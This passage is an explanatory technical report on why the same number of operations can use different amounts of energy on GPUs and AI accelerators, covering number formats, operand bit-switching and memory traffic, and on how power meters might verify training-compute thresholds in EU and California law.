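# Why the same number of operations can use different amounts of energy on GPUs and AI accelerators

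## Operations, energy and the idea of counting one from the other

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. AI developers use GPUs and similar chips, such as Google's TPUs, to train and run neural networks. This work consists overwhelmingly of additions and multiplications. Each one uses a little electrical energy, but the amount varies. Two programs can execute the same number of additions and multiplications on the same GPU, and one can use several times as much energy as the other.

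The energy used by a given number of operations depends on the format of the numbers and even their values, as well as on voltage, memory traffic and time spent waiting for other chips. Engineers care about this variation because electricity is expensive. It also matters to regulators because some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of operations, and researchers have proposed checking that number with a power meter.

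### Counting operations

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers using a large set of adjustable values called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps. In each step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the network (the forward pass), compare the output with the correct text, and work backwards to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass).

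Nearly all the arithmetic in both passes is matrix multiplication, which programmers abbreviate as GEMM. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To compute one entry of the product, the GPU takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If the first matrix has M rows and K columns and the second has K rows and N columns, the product has M × N entries and each needs K multiply-adds. An operation here means one addition or one multiplication, so a multiply-add counts as two and the whole product takes 2MNK operations. Multiplying two square matrices with 2,048 rows each takes about 17 billion operations. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has a published peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it could in principle finish in 55 microseconds.

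A FLOP is an operation on floating-point numbers, which the chip stores as a string of digits and an exponent. The number format does not affect the operation count. A multiply-add counts as two operations whether it uses 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32) or 8-bit integers (INT8), although the INT8 version needs far less circuitry.

The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for a whole training run. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiply-add, or two operations, for every token (a piece of text about the length of a short word). The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, because the GPU has to compute how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. With P parameters and D tokens, the total is about 6 × P × D. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose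 AI models* (2025) applies this formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

### Power and energy

The joule is the unit of energy. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and its unit is the watt, which is one joule per second. Dividing a chip's power by the number of operations it executes per second gives its energy per operation. The result is very small, so the usual unit is the picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule.

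A chip can draw less power yet use more energy per operation. A hypothetical chip that draws 400 watts while executing 200 trillion operations per second uses 2 pJ per operation. If a different task keeps it fetching data from memory, it might draw only 300 watts but execute only 100 trillion operations per second. Its energy per operation then rises to 3 pJ, because its speed halves while its power falls by only a quarter. A job of 10^18 operations would take 5,000 seconds and 2 million joules at the first rate, and 10,000 seconds and 3 million joules at the second.

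### Where the power goes

The arithmetic units are the circuits that multiply and add. An A100 has general-purpose ones, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores, and specialised ones for matrix multiplication, called tensor cores. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists published peak speeds from 19.5 trillion operations per second for FP32 on the CUDA cores to 624 trillion for INT8 on the tensor cores.

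These units need a constant supply of operands, the values that go into each operation. Registers, which sit right beside the arithmetic units, hold the values in immediate use. Caches are larger stores elsewhere on the same chip. Main memory is larger still, with tens of gigabytes on a data-centre GPU, and sits in separate chips next to the processor. The further a value travels, the more wiring and circuitry must switch to move it. Kimpson and colleagues cite the engineer Mark Horowitz's estimate that an access to main memory uses about a hundred times as much energy as an access to memory on the chip. Large matrix multiplications need less data movement per operation because they use each value many times once it has arrived. Engineers call the number of operations per byte moved the arithmetic intensity.

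Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, which exchange results through links inside each server and network cables between servers. The circuits that send and receive this data also draw power.

The equipment draws some power, called baseline power, whether or not any operations run. Transistors let a small current through even when they are not switching (leakage), memory needs regular refreshing to keep its contents, and fans and voltage converters also use power. Baseline power varies. When Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 with no work running, it drew 62.9 watts when the card was cold and no program had opened it, and 96.2 watts immediately after a heavy workload.

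### A simple model

A short formula covers most of this:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + baseline power

Kimpson and colleagues write power as P = rF + P₀, where r is the energy per operation, F is the rate of operations and P₀ is the baseline power. The energy used to move operands counts towards r, because the chip uses that energy only when it is working.

Dividing the formula by F gives P/F = r + P₀/F. "Energy per operation" can therefore mean either P/F, which includes a share of the baseline, or r, which leaves it out. Suppose the invented chip has a baseline of 100 watts. The 2 pJ per operation on its first task consists of 1.5 pJ for the operation itself and 0.5 pJ of baseline. The 3 pJ on its second task consists of 2 pJ and 1 pJ. Half of the increase came from operations that used more energy themselves, and half from spreading the same 100 watts over fewer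 operations per second.

The two figures differ greatly on real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues ran an A100 through a series of ten-second windows, each containing the same block of work, then a varying number of extra matrix multiplications on zeros, then idling for the rest of the time. Energy rose linearly with the number of extra operations. The slope, which is the energy each extra operation adds beyond idling, was 0.53 pJ for INT8 and 0.77 pJ for 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16). Dividing the total energy of the same multiplications by the number of operations gave figures that were higher by 0.26 pJ for INT8 and 0.39 pJ for FP16. The difference was smaller for INT8 because its operations ran faster, so each one included less baseline energy. A figure for energy per operation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes the baseline.

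r varies widely, even on a single chip. In another experiment on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues varied the number format, the values in the matrices and where the chip kept its operands. The energy per operation, including the baseline, ranged from 0.786 pJ to 19.5 pJ, a factor of about 25. The rest of this report is mainly about why r varies and how much each cause contributes.

### Operations required and operations executed

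The formula 6PD counts the operations that the model's mathematics requires. The hardware usually executes more than that.

Much of the excess can come from recomputation. The backward pass uses intermediate results (activations) from the forward pass, and in a large model these can take up more memory than the GPUs have. Developers often have the GPU discard most of them and calculate them again when needed. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token to the original six, an increase of one third, while recomputing only some adds less.

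Padding adds operations as well. A kernel (one program launched on a GPU, such as a single matrix multiplication) typically works through its matrices in blocks of a fixed size. If the blocks are 128 columns wide and the matrix has 130 columns, the kernel fills the rest of the second block with zeros and does the arithmetic for 256 columns. Developers can cause the same waste on a larger scale when they add dummy tokens to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. Multiplying zeros still uses a little energy, as the 0.53 and 0.77 pJ figures above show.

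Energy use depends on the operations that are executed, so Kimpson and colleagues count those. The EU's legal count is different. In its annex, the European Commission tells providers that they need not include recomputation of activations, tests of the finished model, or failed experiments in generating training data. They should include the operations used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even for samples they later discarded. A meter at the data centre would record the energy used for all of this work. If an honest developer recomputes every activation, a perfect count of executed operations would be about a third higher than the 6PD formula gives.

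The distinction also affects the annex's other estimation method, in which the provider multiplies the number of GPUs by the seconds they ran, their peak rate and their average utilisation. For an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, and arrives at about 10^23 operations. Utilisation in this formula has to mean operations per second as a share of the peak. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display is instead the share of time in which the chip was busy with anything, and using it would often inflate the estimate. A developer who measures the correct utilisation from executed operations will still count the recomputation unless they subtract it.

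### Why anyone would count operations with a power meter

Training computation is a rough proxy for how capable a model is, and lawmakers have used it to decide which models need extra oversight. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

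California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a definition the California Department of Technology also quotes. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Including integer operations closes a possible loophole for training in formats such as INT8. The European guidelines likewise tell providers to count every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision. Neither rule accounts for how much energy an operation uses.

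Both thresholds depend in practice on what developers report about themselves. European providers choose their own estimation method, and the Commission asks only that the result be accurate to within 30% in their best judgement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about their models while giving government bodies the power to verify it, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. An operation count is hard to verify from outside, which California's legislators seem to have recognised. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify which models the law covers.

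European law already allows energy use to substitute for a direct count of operations. Annex XIII of the AI Act (as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model as posing systemic risk. One is the amount of training computation, which the Commission may measure in floating-point operations or infer from other variables, including the estimated energy consumption of the training.

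The stronger case for power meters comes from proposals for international agreements, where rival states would have little reason to believe each other's reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, one of which uses sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. Inspectors could add these to existing data centres without replacing the GPUs, and the readings would not pass through hardware or software that the developer controls, as readings from a GPU's own activity counters do. The inspectors would then multiply the measured energy by the chips' operations per joule and compare the result with the developer's declaration. Baker and colleagues caution that the approach still has unsolved technical problems.

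One difficulty in estimating operations from energy is that the energy per operation varies, even within one number format. Suppose inspectors know that a run used FP16 throughout, and their meters show that the GPUs consumed 6.1 gigawatt-hours. In the A100 experiment, each FP16 operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, including the baseline. At the higher figure, 6.1 gigawatt-hours is enough for 10^25 operations, which is the European threshold, and at the lower figure it is enough for twice as many. Real training is unlikely to stay at either extreme for months, because the matrices in that experiment ranged from all zeros to values chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible. The range for an ordinary run is probably narrower, but it would have to be much narrower to match the 30% margin that the Commission asks of developers who know exactly what they ran.

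## Switching circuits and number formats

The circuits that multiply and add consist of transistors, which are electrical switches. When a GPU multiplies two numbers, the voltage changes on many of the wires between these transistors, and every change uses a little energy. The energy an operation uses therefore depends on how many wires change voltage and how much energy each change takes. In tests on an A100, the number format affected total energy use more than the operand values or the location of the data did.

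### One logic gate

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that computes one simple function. The simplest, an inverter, outputs 1 when its input is 0 and 0 when its input is 1. Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which an inverter has two transistors. One connects the output wire to the power supply and the other connects it to ground, which is at zero volts. The input turns one transistor on and the other off, so the output wire is either at the supply voltage, which stands for 1, or at zero volts, which stands for 0.

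A wire's capacitance, C, is the amount of charge it holds per volt, so at the supply voltage, V, it holds a small charge of CV. To change the wire from 0 to 1, the supply delivers this charge at voltage V, which takes CV² of energy. Half of that energy is stored on the wire, and the other half turns into heat as the charge passes through the transistor. When the wire goes back to 0, the charge drains to ground and the stored half becomes heat too. Each change therefore produces ½CV² of heat. In the talk *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2023) uses this formula to organise the ways of saving energy on a chip.

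If a logic gate's input stays the same, its output does too and no charge moves. A gate that outputs 1 for a million clock cycles uses no switching energy in that time.

Real gates lose energy in two other ways. When the output changes, both transistors briefly conduct, and some current flows straight from the supply to ground. This happens only when the gate switches, so Kimpson and colleagues treat it as a small addition to the capacitance. The other loss is leakage, which is part of the baseline power.

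### From one gate to a whole chip

A chip's clock sends out a regular pulse, more than a billion times a second on an A100 at work, and the circuits take in new values at each pulse. A standard formula adds up the switching of all the gates:

P = αCV²f + P_stat

- P is the chip's power in watts.
- α, the activity factor, is the fraction of the capacitance that switches in a clock cycle. It is 0 if every gate keeps its value.
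- C is now the total capacitance of the chip's logic.
- V is the supply voltage, which is close to 1 volt on modern accelerators.
- f is the clock frequency in cycles per second.
- P_stat is static power, such as leakage.

Suppose the chip completes N operations in each cycle. Its rate of operations is then F = Nf. Dividing the switching term by this rate gives r, the energy per operation without baseline power:

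r = αCV²f / (Nf) = α(C/N)V²

The clock frequency cancels out of the switching energy per operation. If the clock runs at half the speed and the voltage stays the same, the chip draws half the switching power and completes half as many operations per second, so each operation uses the same switching energy. That energy depends on the square of the voltage, so a 10% lower voltage reduces it by 19%. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so clock frequency still affects the switching energy indirectly. A slower clock also spreads the baseline power over fewer operations per second, which increases the baseline energy per operation.

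Kimpson and colleagues tested whether power rises linearly with the rate of operations. They ran matrix multiplications of ten different shapes on an A100, with rates that differed by a factor of 60 or more. A straight line fit the compute-bound shapes, those limited by arithmetic speed, very closely (R² = 0.99), but the points scattered much more when they included the other shapes. The formula works for one kind of workload at a time, because a different workload can have a different r on the same chip.

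### Four factors

The term C/N is the capacitance available to switch per operation. It depends on how wide the numbers are and on how far they have to travel, so Kimpson and colleagues split it in two. That leaves four factors:

energy per operation ≈ number format × operand values × data location × voltage²

The operand values determine α, because a wire switches only when the next value on it differs from the previous one. The section "How the values being multiplied change power" has the measurements. "Memory traffic and memory-bound work" covers data location, and "Power limits and clock changes" covers voltage, which the chip adjusts together with its clock.

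This is only one way to divide up the energy, and the factors overlap. For example, a wider number format needs a bigger multiplier and also sends more bits over the wires between the memory and the multiplier.

### Why wider numbers use more energy

FP32 uses 1 bit for a number's sign, 8 for its exponent and 23 for its fraction, which is the digits after a leading 1. The format does not need to store that 1, but it still counts as a digit, so an FP32 number has 24 significant bits.

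Chips multiply binary numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper. They multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, shift the results into place and add them up. Two numbers with 24 significant bits produce 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, and each product needs its own gate and circuitry to add it to the rest. Designers can reduce this work, but it still grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

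| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Significant bits | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 24 | 576 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 121 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 64 |
| INT8 | none | none | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

TF32 is an Nvidia format for speeding up FP32 work. The GPU keeps each number in 32 bits of memory but multiplies only the first 11 significant bits.

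Addition needs only roughly one small circuit per digit, so its energy grows in proportion to the width of the numbers. In Dally's summary, narrower numbers take less energy to move, and the energy used for arithmetic falls with the square of their width.

The best-known figures for the energy these operations use come from *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014). A slide by the MIT engineer Vivienne Sze reproduces them. Adding two integers took 0.03 pJ at 8 bits and 0.1 pJ at 32 bits, about three times as much. Multiplying them took 0.2 pJ at 8 bits and 3.1 pJ at 32 bits, about 16 times as much, as the square rule predicts. A floating-point multiplication took 1.1 pJ in FP16 and 3.7 pJ in FP32. A floating-point addition took less, 0.4 pJ in FP16 and 0.9 pJ in FP32, but still much more than an integer addition because the chip has to line up the digits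 of the two numbers first. Reading a 32-bit value took 5 pJ from a small on-chip memory and 640 pJ from main memory.

These figures are for chips with 45-nanometre transistors, a much older generation than the A100's 7-nanometre ones. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), a reader's notes on a paper about one of Google's AI chips, lists how much the energy used by each component fell between the two generations. Multipliers improved by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 and adders by 2.4 to 4.3, but on-chip memory improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 and wires by less than 2. Main memory improved by 6.3 because of a new kind of memory that sits close to the processor. Horowitz's ranking, in which arithmetic uses the least energy and main memory the most, is still useful, but his absolute numbers are out of date. Moving and storing values on the chip now takes a larger share of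 its energy than it did then.

### Spreading the cost of an instruction

Before a processor can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the operands from registers. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 pJ on a 45-nanometre chip. An FP16 multiply-add takes 1.5 pJ. If an instruction performs a single multiply-add, about 95% of the energy is overhead.

Tensor cores reduce this waste by doing many multiply-adds per instruction. The FP16 matrix instruction in Dally's comparison uses 110 pJ for arithmetic, enough for roughly 70 multiply-adds at 1.5 pJ each. The same 30 pJ of overhead brings the total to 140 pJ, or about 2 pJ per multiply-add, compared with 31.5 pJ when each multiply-add has its own instruction. Both cases use the same number format, so this saving is separate from the benefit of using smaller numbers.

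Instructions have since become much larger. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the A100 and the H800, a GPU from Nvidia's next generation, Hopper. The largest FP16 instruction tested on the A100 multiplies a 16 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 8 matrix, which takes 4,096 operations. On the H800, a single instruction can multiply a 64 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 256 matrix, which takes 524,288. The energy used to fetch and decode the instruction is then negligible. Larger blocks also save energy on operands, because the chip uses each value in the first matrix for 256 multiply-adds after reading it.

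### Five formats on an A100

The 25-fold range given earlier for the A100 comes from a test by Kimpson and colleagues. They multiplied matrices in all 60 combinations of five formats (FP32, TF32, FP16, BF16 and INT8), two data locations and six kinds of operand values. All the matrices were 2,048 by 2,048, so each multiplication took about 17 billion operations.

For each combination, the GPU repeated the multiplication for about 1.5 seconds while a counter on the chip recorded the energy. The researchers used the median of several such readings. They shuffled the order of the tests and repeatedly retested one reference combination, in case the results drifted as the chip warmed up. They did not have permission to fix the clock, but it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, so the voltage probably varied little.

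INT8 on zeros used the least energy of any combination, at 0.786 pJ per operation including baseline power. FP32 on values chosen to flip as many bits as possible used the most, at 19.5 pJ. Multiplying these matrices once therefore took between 0.014 and 0.34 joules.

Kimpson and colleagues compared the formats that used the most and least energy while keeping the data location and operand values the same. Across all 12 pairings of location and values, the median ratio was 13.5. INT8 used the least energy, followed by BF16 and FP16 (about equal), then TF32, then FP32. Changing only the operand values changed energy use by a factor of 1.88, and changing only the data location changed it by a factor of 1.04. Multiplying the three ratios gives 26.5, close to the full range of 24.8, so the factors were nearly independent in this test. These results all come from one A100, but the key measurements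 agreed to within 2–3% when the researchers repeated them on three more.

Most of the range in energy per operation comes from differences in how fast the GPU runs each format. The A100's published peak is 19.5 trillion operations per second for FP32, 156 trillion for TF32, 312 trillion for FP16 and BF16, and 624 trillion for INT8. At 19.5 pJ per operation, running FP32 at its peak would take 380 watts. The researchers' INT8 program reached 308 trillion operations per second, which at 0.786 pJ per operation takes about 240 watts. The INT8 program therefore performs about 16 times as many operations per second as FP32 would at its peak, while using less power.

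The figure of 13.5 also depends on the software. The INT8 program ran at half the published INT8 peak, while the FP16 program reached 247 trillion operations per second, or 79% of the FP16 peak. A faster INT8 program would have spread the baseline power over more operations, which would probably have widened the gap between the formats.

The comparison also includes the benefit of larger instructions, because the A100 runs ordinary FP32 on its CUDA cores and the other four formats on its tensor cores. When Luo and colleagues compared formats using only tensor-core instructions on an A100, TF32 used 4.8 times as much energy per operation as INT8. If their result carries over, the remaining factor of nearly three comes from the step between TF32 and FP32, which widens the numbers and moves the work from tensor cores to CUDA cores.

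### FP8 on Hopper

Hopper GPUs added support for FP8. Luo and colleagues ran the same instruction billions of times on each chip and divided the rate of operations by the power. The table shows their results converted to picojoules per operation, including baseline power. "Older" instructions work on both GPUs, while "new" ones work only on Hopper.

| Format | A100, older instructions | H800, older instructions | H800, new instructions, random values |
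|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 1.41 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| FP16 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| FP8 | not supported | not tested | 0.29 |
| INT8 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The A100 figures are lower than those from Kimpson and colleagues because this test used single instructions and moved hardly any data to or from memory. Within each column, halving the number of bits roughly halves the energy. 8-bit integers (INT8) and 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) use nearly the same energy.

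Luo and colleagues conclude that the older instructions are more energy-efficient than the new ones, but this may not hold when both process the same values. When they filled the matrices with zeros, the new FP16 instruction ran at 688 trillion operations per second on less than 200 watts. That is below 0.29 pJ per operation, compared with 0.40 pJ for the older instruction. A fair comparison would need the same values in both tests.

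In the last column, the H800 was at its 350-watt power limit in every format. It slowed its clock to between 1,260 and 1,425 MHz to stay within that limit, so the voltage may have differed slightly between formats. With the power fixed, the format that completes the most operations per second also uses the least energy per operation.

In these results, energy followed the number of bits the chip stores for each value (32 for TF32, 16 for FP16 and BF16, and 8 for FP8) more closely than the square rule for multipliers. TF32 and FP16 both have 11 significant bits and need equally large multipliers, yet TF32 used 1.8 times as much energy on the H800 with random values. Going from FP16 to FP8 (E4M3) cuts the number of one-bit products from 121 to 16, but the energy only halved. On the A100, BF16 used about as much energy as FP16, even though it needs about half as many one-bit products.

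The likely reason is that most of the energy goes to moving and holding operands, and this energy grows in proportion to operand width. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the logic alone uses about 0.15 pJ per FP16 operation, a quarter of what Luo and colleagues measured on the H800 with random values. Another possible reason is that the tensor cores share some circuits between formats, so a narrower format does not get a correspondingly smaller multiplier.

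### FP4 and imitation FP32 on Blackwell

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, added FP6 and FP4. There is less evidence on energy here. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, measured speeds on the B200, a data-centre Blackwell GPU. They report 1,930 trillion operations per second for FP16, 3,851 trillion for FP8 and 7,700 trillion for FP4. Another table in the same paper lists rates half as high for these formats, but in both tables the speed doubles each time the width halves.

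Dividing the chip's power limit by these speeds gives a rough ceiling on the energy per operation. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) lists the B200's limit as 1,000 watts. If the chip can sustain the higher set of rates within that limit, an operation uses at most 0.52 pJ in FP16, 0.26 pJ in FP8 and 0.13 pJ in FP4. With the lower set, the ceilings are twice as high. Actual energy use in BF16 and FP16 is probably not far below the ceiling, since Zand and colleagues found that a large image-recognition model in BF16 drew 93–97% of the power limit. They did not report power for FP4, which could be well under 1,000 watts.

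*Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) measured power by format on the RTX 5080, a Blackwell gaming card. The card drew 16.8 watts in FP4, 39–47 watts in FP6 and about 47 watts in FP8. Comparing energy per operation also requires the rate of operations in each format, so the power figures alone don't establish that FP4 uses a third of the energy of FP8. The test load was also very light, and the compiled program used the FP8 instruction even when the inputs were FP4.

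A better-controlled comparison on Blackwell concerns FP32. A GPU can imitate FP32 on its tensor cores by splitting each number into three BF16 numbers, which hold 8 significant bits each and 24 in total. Multiplying two numbers split this way takes nine BF16 multiplications, because each part of one must be multiplied by each part of the other. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compared this method with ordinary FP32 on a GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with a conventional processor. The matrices contained normally distributed random values.

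For matrices of size 2,048 or larger, the imitation completed about 40% more useful operations per joule on average. Ordinary FP32 drew less power but took more than twice as long. The imitation therefore used nearly 30% less energy for the same matrix product, despite executing about nine times as many operations. If splitting the numbers used little energy, each BF16 operation used roughly one-thirteenth as much energy as an FP32 operation. An operation count based on matrix size would be the same for both methods, despite the ninefold difference in operations executed.

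### Small formats in real models

Training or running a model in a small format does not give the full saving, because some of the work stays in larger formats and converting between formats takes time and energy. To use FP8 on a Hopper GPU, for example, Nvidia's Transformer Engine library finds the largest value in the input, scales the other values to fit FP8's narrow range, multiplies the matrices and scales the result back. Luo and colleagues found that multiplication took only 25% of the time for matrices of size 4,096, and preparation took the rest. For size 16,384, multiplication took 85%. FP8 was almost twice as fast as FP16 at the larger size, but could be slower on small matrices.

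Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy of a realistic INT8 workload on an A100. They took one layer from the language model Pythia-6.9B, converted its weights to INT8 and ran it on real text. The large matrix multiplications used INT8, but the attention step, in which the model relates each token to the others, stayed in FP16. They tested two versions with different proportions of attention.

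Each extra operation used 2.54 pJ in one version and 3.21 pJ in the other, excluding baseline power. Both figures are five to six times the 0.53 pJ for INT8 multiplications on zeros. They also exceed the 2.19 pJ, including baseline power, for the plain FP16 multiplication that used the most energy in the 60-combination test. Real operand values, the FP16 attention and the scaling steps all add energy, but the measurement does not separate their contributions.

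## How the values being multiplied change power

Multiplying two matrices of random numbers uses more energy than multiplying two matrices of zeros, even though the GPU executes the same operations in the same format. On an A100, it uses nearly twice as much. This is probably because switching the voltage on a wire uses energy, and a stream of zeros never switches it.

### Counting bit flips by hand

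BF16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The stored exponent is the real exponent plus 127. The number 1.0 is 1 × 2^0, so its stored exponent is 127, or 01111111 in binary. The number 2.0 is 1 × 2^1, so its stored exponent is 128, or 10000000.

| Value | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Bits that differ from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 01111111 | 0000000 | 0 |
| 1.0078125 | 0 | 01111111 | 0000001 | 1 |
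| −1.0 | 1 | 01111111 | 0000000 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 10000000 | 0000000 | 8 |

If the 16 wires leading into a multiplier carry the BF16 value 1.0 and the next value is 2.0, all eight exponent bits flip. If the next value is instead 1.0078125, the smallest BF16 number above 1, one bit flips. If it is another 1.0, no bits flip.

The order of the values therefore affects power, as do the values themselves. A multiplier that receives four 1.0s and four 2.0s does eight multiplications whatever their order. If the values alternate, the input changes seven times and 56 bits flip. If the 1.0s all come first, the input changes once and 8 bits flip.

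Flips on the input wires cause more flips inside the multiplier, and how many depends on the other operand. The multiplier forms one-bit products, each of which is 1 only if both of its bits are 1. A fraction bit in a BF16 operand feeds eight of these products. When that bit flips, none of the eight change if the other operand is zero, and only one changes if it is 1.0, whose significant bits are 10000000. If the other operand is 1.9921875, whose significant bits are 11111111, all eight change, and so do the outputs of many of the adders that sum them.

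Counting flips at the input is therefore only a rough guide to energy. The exponent bits go to a small adder rather than the grid of one-bit products, so the eight flips between 1.0 and 2.0 may well use less energy than a few flips in the fraction.

### Random and constant matrices on an A100

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured how input values affect power on Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California. They had an A100 multiply two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices 100 times in FP64, the 64-bit floating-point format common in scientific computing. In one test, every entry of the first matrix was 2.0 and every entry of the second was 0.5. In the other, each entry was a random number between 0 and 1.

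The GPU drew about 239 watts on the constant matrices and 398 watts on the random ones, 67% more. It was also slightly slower on the random ones, at 18.6 trillion operations per second compared with 19.4 trillion. The energy per operation, including baseline power, was:

- random: 398 W ÷ 18.6 trillion per second = 21.4 pJ
- constant: 239 W ÷ 19.4 trillion per second = 12.3 pJ

Each of these multiplications takes 8.8 trillion operations, but one on random values used about 188 joules and one on constants used about 108 joules, a ratio of 1.74.

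Both cases include baseline power, which makes the ratio between them look smaller. Bhalachandra and colleagues did not report baseline power, but other A100s have idled at roughly 60 to 100 watts. Subtracting 80 watts from both cases would leave 17.1 and 8.2 pJ, a ratio of about 2.1.

The power limit probably shrinks the ratio too. The random case was running at or near the card's 400-watt limit. If the GPU lowered its clock to stay under that limit, which would explain the lower speed, it probably lowered its voltage as well. Each random operation would then have used less energy than at the full clock.

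Bhalachandra and colleagues attribute the extra 159 watts to switching in the path that data takes from memory to the arithmetic units. They divide the 159 watts by 19.4 trillion operations per second to estimate that the arithmetic units use at most about 8 pJ per operation. This is an upper bound because it also includes the energy for moving data through main memory, caches and registers. Some of the 159 watts may also be leakage, which increases as a chip gets hotter.

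Even the constant matrices caused some switching. Each multiplication was 2.0 × 0.5, so the multiplier kept getting the same inputs and producing 1.0. But the GPU added each product to a running total, so the adder's output went up by one each time.

### Blocks, stripes and checkerboards

To find out which property of the random matrices affected power, Bhalachandra and colleagues tried matrices that were half random numbers and half zeros, and varied only the arrangement. They began with one large block of random rows or columns and one large block of zeros, then divided these into thinner and thinner alternating stripes.

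Power rose as the stripes became thinner, mainly once the values changed more often than every 16 rows or columns. With the thinnest stripes, multiplying the half-zero matrices took as much power as multiplying fully random ones. The share of zeros stayed at 50% throughout, so the arrangement must have caused the increase.

They then replaced all the random numbers with a single non-zero constant, so each matrix contained only that constant and zero. With stripes, power fell sharply and never rose above about 75% of the 400-watt limit. With a checkerboard, in which the constant and zero alternate along both rows and columns, power came close to the limit.

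The difference makes sense if changes between neighbouring values use the energy. As the GPU works along a row of the first striped matrix and down a column of the second, it keeps reading the same value until it moves to another row or column. In a checkerboard matrix, the values alternate along both rows and columns.

The checkerboard is also evidence that the A100 does not save much energy by detecting zeros. When both matrices are checkerboards, every product for half of the output entries is constant × zero, and the products for the other half alternate between constant × constant and zero × zero. Three-quarters of the products are therefore zero, yet the GPU drew nearly as much power as it did on random numbers.

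In another series of tests, Bhalachandra and colleagues started with matrices that were almost entirely zeros and added rows and columns of random values. Power climbed quickly once about 6% of the entries were random, or roughly one row in 16, so multiplying mostly-zero matrices can still use much more power than multiplying all-zero ones.

Near the GPU's power limit, these results are less precise than they look. At the limit, the GPU slows down to hold its power at about 400 watts, however much its circuits switch. Two patterns that both draw 400 watts may therefore use different amounts of energy per operation, which a comparison of watts alone would not show.

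### Distribution, bits, order and zeros

*Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, 2024), a later study, mostly avoided this problem by using smaller matrices. It multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100 with a 300-watt limit, a size chosen because it was the largest power of two that did not consistently make the GPU slow down. For each format, the time per matrix multiplication stayed the same to within about a microsecond, so any change in power was also a change in energy per operation.

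One study tested FP32, INT8, FP16 on the ordinary arithmetic units, and FP16 on the tensor cores. For each, it varied the distribution of the values, the similarity of their bits, their order and the number of zeros. These variations changed power by up to 38%.

Gregersen and colleagues filled the matrices with normally distributed numbers (a bell curve) centred on zero and found that changing the standard deviation, or spread, had no significant effect on power. For floating-point formats, a simple explanation is that doubling every number adds one to each exponent and leaves the sign and fraction unchanged, so the bits vary as much as before. For INT8, the explanation is that most chips store −1 as 11111111 and 1 as 00000001, so even tiny values flip most of their bits when the sign changes.

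Moving the centre of the bell curve away from zero reduced power in the floating-point formats. With a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, nearly all the values lie between 697 and 703, so they share a sign, an exponent and the leading digits of the fraction. FP16 can represent only multiples of 0.5 in that range, so the matrix would contain little more than a dozen different numbers. Gregersen and colleagues also tested drawing values from a small set directly and found that it lowered power.

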